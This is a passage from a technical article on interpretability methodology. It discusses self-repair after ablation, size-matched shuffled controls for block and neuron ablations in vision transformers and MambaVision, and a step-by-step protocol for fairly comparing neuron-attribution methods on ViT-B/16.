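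Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later units contribute at each dose. A unit's contribution $E_r$ is how far the preference for the right verdict falls when the unit gets the value it would have on the partner statement. Between −1 and +1, it roughly follows a straight line:

$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. For example, with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r=-2$, the unit contributes −1.5 in the intact model and +0.5 at a dose of 0. Both values lie on the same line, although the change of sign can look like a repair of the damage. Intermediate doses can distinguish this linear response from a backup that switches on only when the signal disappears. At a dose of ½, the linear unit contributes −0.5, while such a backup would still contribute −1.5.

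Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

The law wouldn't cover zeroing the stripes neuron, because responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues also tested it on only one task, read the answer at one position, and chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. A good fit over a short range shows that the response is smooth, but it doesn't show that the response must be a straight line.

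This account is compatible with work on finding backup components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the main attention heads for a task in GPT-2 Small and then measured how much more the other heads mattered. This identified the known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking from the intact model. A ranking from the intact model can miss a unit even if the unit's slope never changes. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r=2$ and $\gamma_r=-2$ contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 at a dose of 0.

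### How much of this applies to vision transformers

All the evidence for the linear law comes from language models, but *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in models that make predictions from tables. Their performance drops right after an intervention and recovers in later layers. In one of these models, however, interventions in early layers usually had lasting effects.

For CLIP, the gap between second-order and indirect effects in layer 9 is consistent with self-repair but doesn't measure it. Apparently no one has measured self-repair for single neurons in a vision transformer. One could do so with pairs of photos that differ in one object, by setting a neuron to five or six values between its activations on the two photos and checking whether later neurons' contributions change linearly.

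If removing one component doesn't change a model's answer, that isn't enough to show self-repair. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed attention heads that make vision-language models answer from prior knowledge instead of from the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 such heads changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any single head wasn't enough. This could happen simply because the heads' effects add up. If the margin is 1.2 and each of three heads contributes 0.5, removing one leaves the answer unchanged and removing all three changes it, even though nothing compensates. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the changed answers required removing more than one head, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

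### Random changes of the same size

Removing a component can also cause damage that has little to do with what the component computes, because some places in a network may be sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which process the patches in sequence.

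They replaced the output $x$ of one attention or Mamba block with its mean $\bar x$, which adds the vector $\bar x - x$ to each token. As a control, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it points in an unrelated direction. They did this for every block on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten shuffles per block. They repeated the test on two models without Mamba layers, DeiT-Small (a plain vision transformer) and Swin-T (which restricts attention to small windows).

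In the table, losses and differences are in percentage points of accuracy. The content share is the typical difference between real and shuffled damage, relative to the typical damage. It is 0 if shuffling reproduces the damage of every block.

| Model | Average loss per block | Largest difference, real vs shuffled | Blocks with a significant difference | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
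| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

When Kousar and Zia replaced block outputs in MambaVision-T with the mean, the most damaging replacement lowered performance by 1.13 points. Shuffled changes to the same block lowered it by 1.29 points. In an ordinary ablation study, this block would have looked like the most important one, even though a random change of the same size does at least as much harm.

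The results for DeiT-Small were very different. In its second layer, the real change caused a drop of 9.7 points and the shuffled one a drop of 5.4, but in the first layer the drops were 1.4 and 10.1. A random perturbation can therefore reduce performance much more than the real one, possibly because shuffling moves large values into entries that are normally small. Kousar and Zia also flipped the signs of random entries, which preserves each entry's size. In MambaVision-T, the overall result was the same.

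Removing the six attention blocks of MambaVision-T one at a time lowered performance by about 3 points in total, while removing them all at once lowered it by 20.6 points. Shuffled changes that kept the alignment between blocks lowered it by 7.8 points when applied together. So the group carries information that single removals don't reveal, but part of the extra damage comes from adding several large changes in related directions. For three of the four strongest pairs of attention blocks, aligned shuffles reproduced nearly all the extra damage.

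These results bear only indirectly on single neurons. Kousar and Zia changed whole blocks and left the MLPs untouched, whereas changing a neuron moves each token along one fixed direction, usually by a small amount. In DeiT-Small, the model most like those used in neuron studies, content mattered most. So the study gives no reason to dismiss neuron ablations in plain vision transformers on the grounds that they measure position.

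The control carries over. Changing neuron $n$ from $a_{n,i}$ to $v$ at token $i$ adds $(v-a_{n,i})\,w_n$ to that token, where $w_n$ is the neuron's vector of output weights. The matched control adds $(v-a_{n,i})\,\Pi w_n$, where $\Pi$ shuffles the entries of $w_n$. This is a better comparison than zeroing random neurons, because many of those are already close to zero.

Matched controls can change how we interpret positive results too. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) damaged one layer of a model, then added back a signal along a chosen direction in the next layer. Performance recovered by 8.0 points. Random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average (22 directions, standard deviation 6.8), so the experiment gives little evidence that the chosen direction works better than a random one.

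### What the output measure can hide

Normalisation can hide a change in a class score, as the formula above shows. Dividing all the scores by the same number changes the probabilities but not the order of the scores, so this alone does not affect accuracy or the rank of the correct class. In MambaVision-T, removing one late attention block lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct class.

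But average accuracy can barely change when the removed neuron matters on only a few images. If removing a neuron made the model misclassify every image in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. That drop could be hard to distinguish from noise, because the accuracy loss from different random shuffles of the same MambaVision-T block had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points.

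Removing a component can also change a model's internal representations while barely affecting its accuracy. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) zeroed the attention output of single early layers. This reduced a measure of how the patch vectors encode position by about 0.08, but changed accuracy by less than half a point. Redundancy can also hide a neuron's role, because if either of two neurons is enough, removing only one changes nothing.

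A large effect doesn't show which concept the changed activations represent. Cirillo and colleagues fed pictures of sounds (spectrograms) to a ViT-B/16. While the model processed the sound of rain, they inserted the first MLP layer's activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner, and the model's answer changed to "vacuum cleaner". They conclude that the early MLP layers are causally responsible for that answer. However, the inserted activations contain information about the whole recording, so inserting them partly amounts to swapping the input and doesn't show that the first layer represents vacuum cleaners.

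One can test what information a component carries by replacing its activations with others, varying one property at a time. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* used four replacements: the original photo's activations, those of a different photo with each patch in its place, the original photo's with the positions scrambled, and the dataset average. It concludes that the restored information was position, not image content. For a neuron labelled "fence", one could substitute its values from the same photo with the fence edited out, and then from a version with another object edited out.

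### Separate routes and combined removals

Researchers can also control which later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero-ablation, freezing the normalisation divisor, or replacing a component's contribution along one route only. The second-order effect in CLIP is an example of the last. Freezing the other routes prevents self-repair but can combine activations that would never occur in the same run. The total effect shows how well the network performs without the neuron, while a route-specific effect shows what the neuron's own signal contributes along that route. A difference between the two is a reason to look for compensation.

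Removing neurons together can detect redundancy, but a ViT-B has about 680 million pairs of neurons to test. Gong and colleagues reduce the computation by removing the most important neurons first and then scoring the rest again, which can reveal neurons that act as backups.

### A protocol for comparing a neuron method with an activation baseline

A fair test of a method such as Neuron Path on a ViT-B/16 could proceed as follows.

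1. Choose the target before selecting any neurons. Use the class the model predicted, not the correct label, and give it to every method that can use it.
2. Use separate images for averages, tuning and testing. Guo and colleagues did this with features of language models, and sets chosen by gradients still had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.
3. Select 1, 5 or 20 neurons per layer with each of six rules: the method under test, largest raw activation, highest activation compared with the same neuron on other images, activation times gradient, single-neuron integrated gradients, and random choice. State which tokens each rule uses.
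4. Replace the neurons' values with their means and with their values from five other images, token by token. Add zeroing and doubling so that readers can compare the results with earlier studies.
5. For the mean replacement, run ten matched controls with shuffled output weights. Use one shuffle for the whole set in each control, so that the changes stay aligned.
6. For every image, record the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up, with the final divisor both free and frozen. Count changed answers in both directions, and report the images with the largest effects as well as the average.
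7. On a smaller sample, remove the selected neurons one at a time and then together. Rerun the selection after the removal to look for backups.
8. Decide in advance how large a difference counts as a win, and compare the methods image by image.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The method wins with zeroing but not with means or swaps | It finds neurons with large constant values that later layers rely on |
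| It wins, but the matched controls do as much damage | It finds neurons that make large changes or sit in sensitive layers |
| It beats raw activation but not activation times gradient | Knowing the target class, or using any gradient at all, accounts for the advantage |
| It wins only when the neurons are removed together | It finds neurons that can replace one another |
| It wins with every replacement and exceeds the matched controls | It finds neurons whose specific output matters more to the prediction |

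Steps 3 to 5 need 324 forward passes per image, not counting the computation needed to select the neurons. For 5,000 test images, that is about 1.6 million passes, roughly equal to running ImageNet's validation set 32 times. If that is too many, the first comparison to run is the neuron method against activation times gradient, using means instead of zeros as replacement values.
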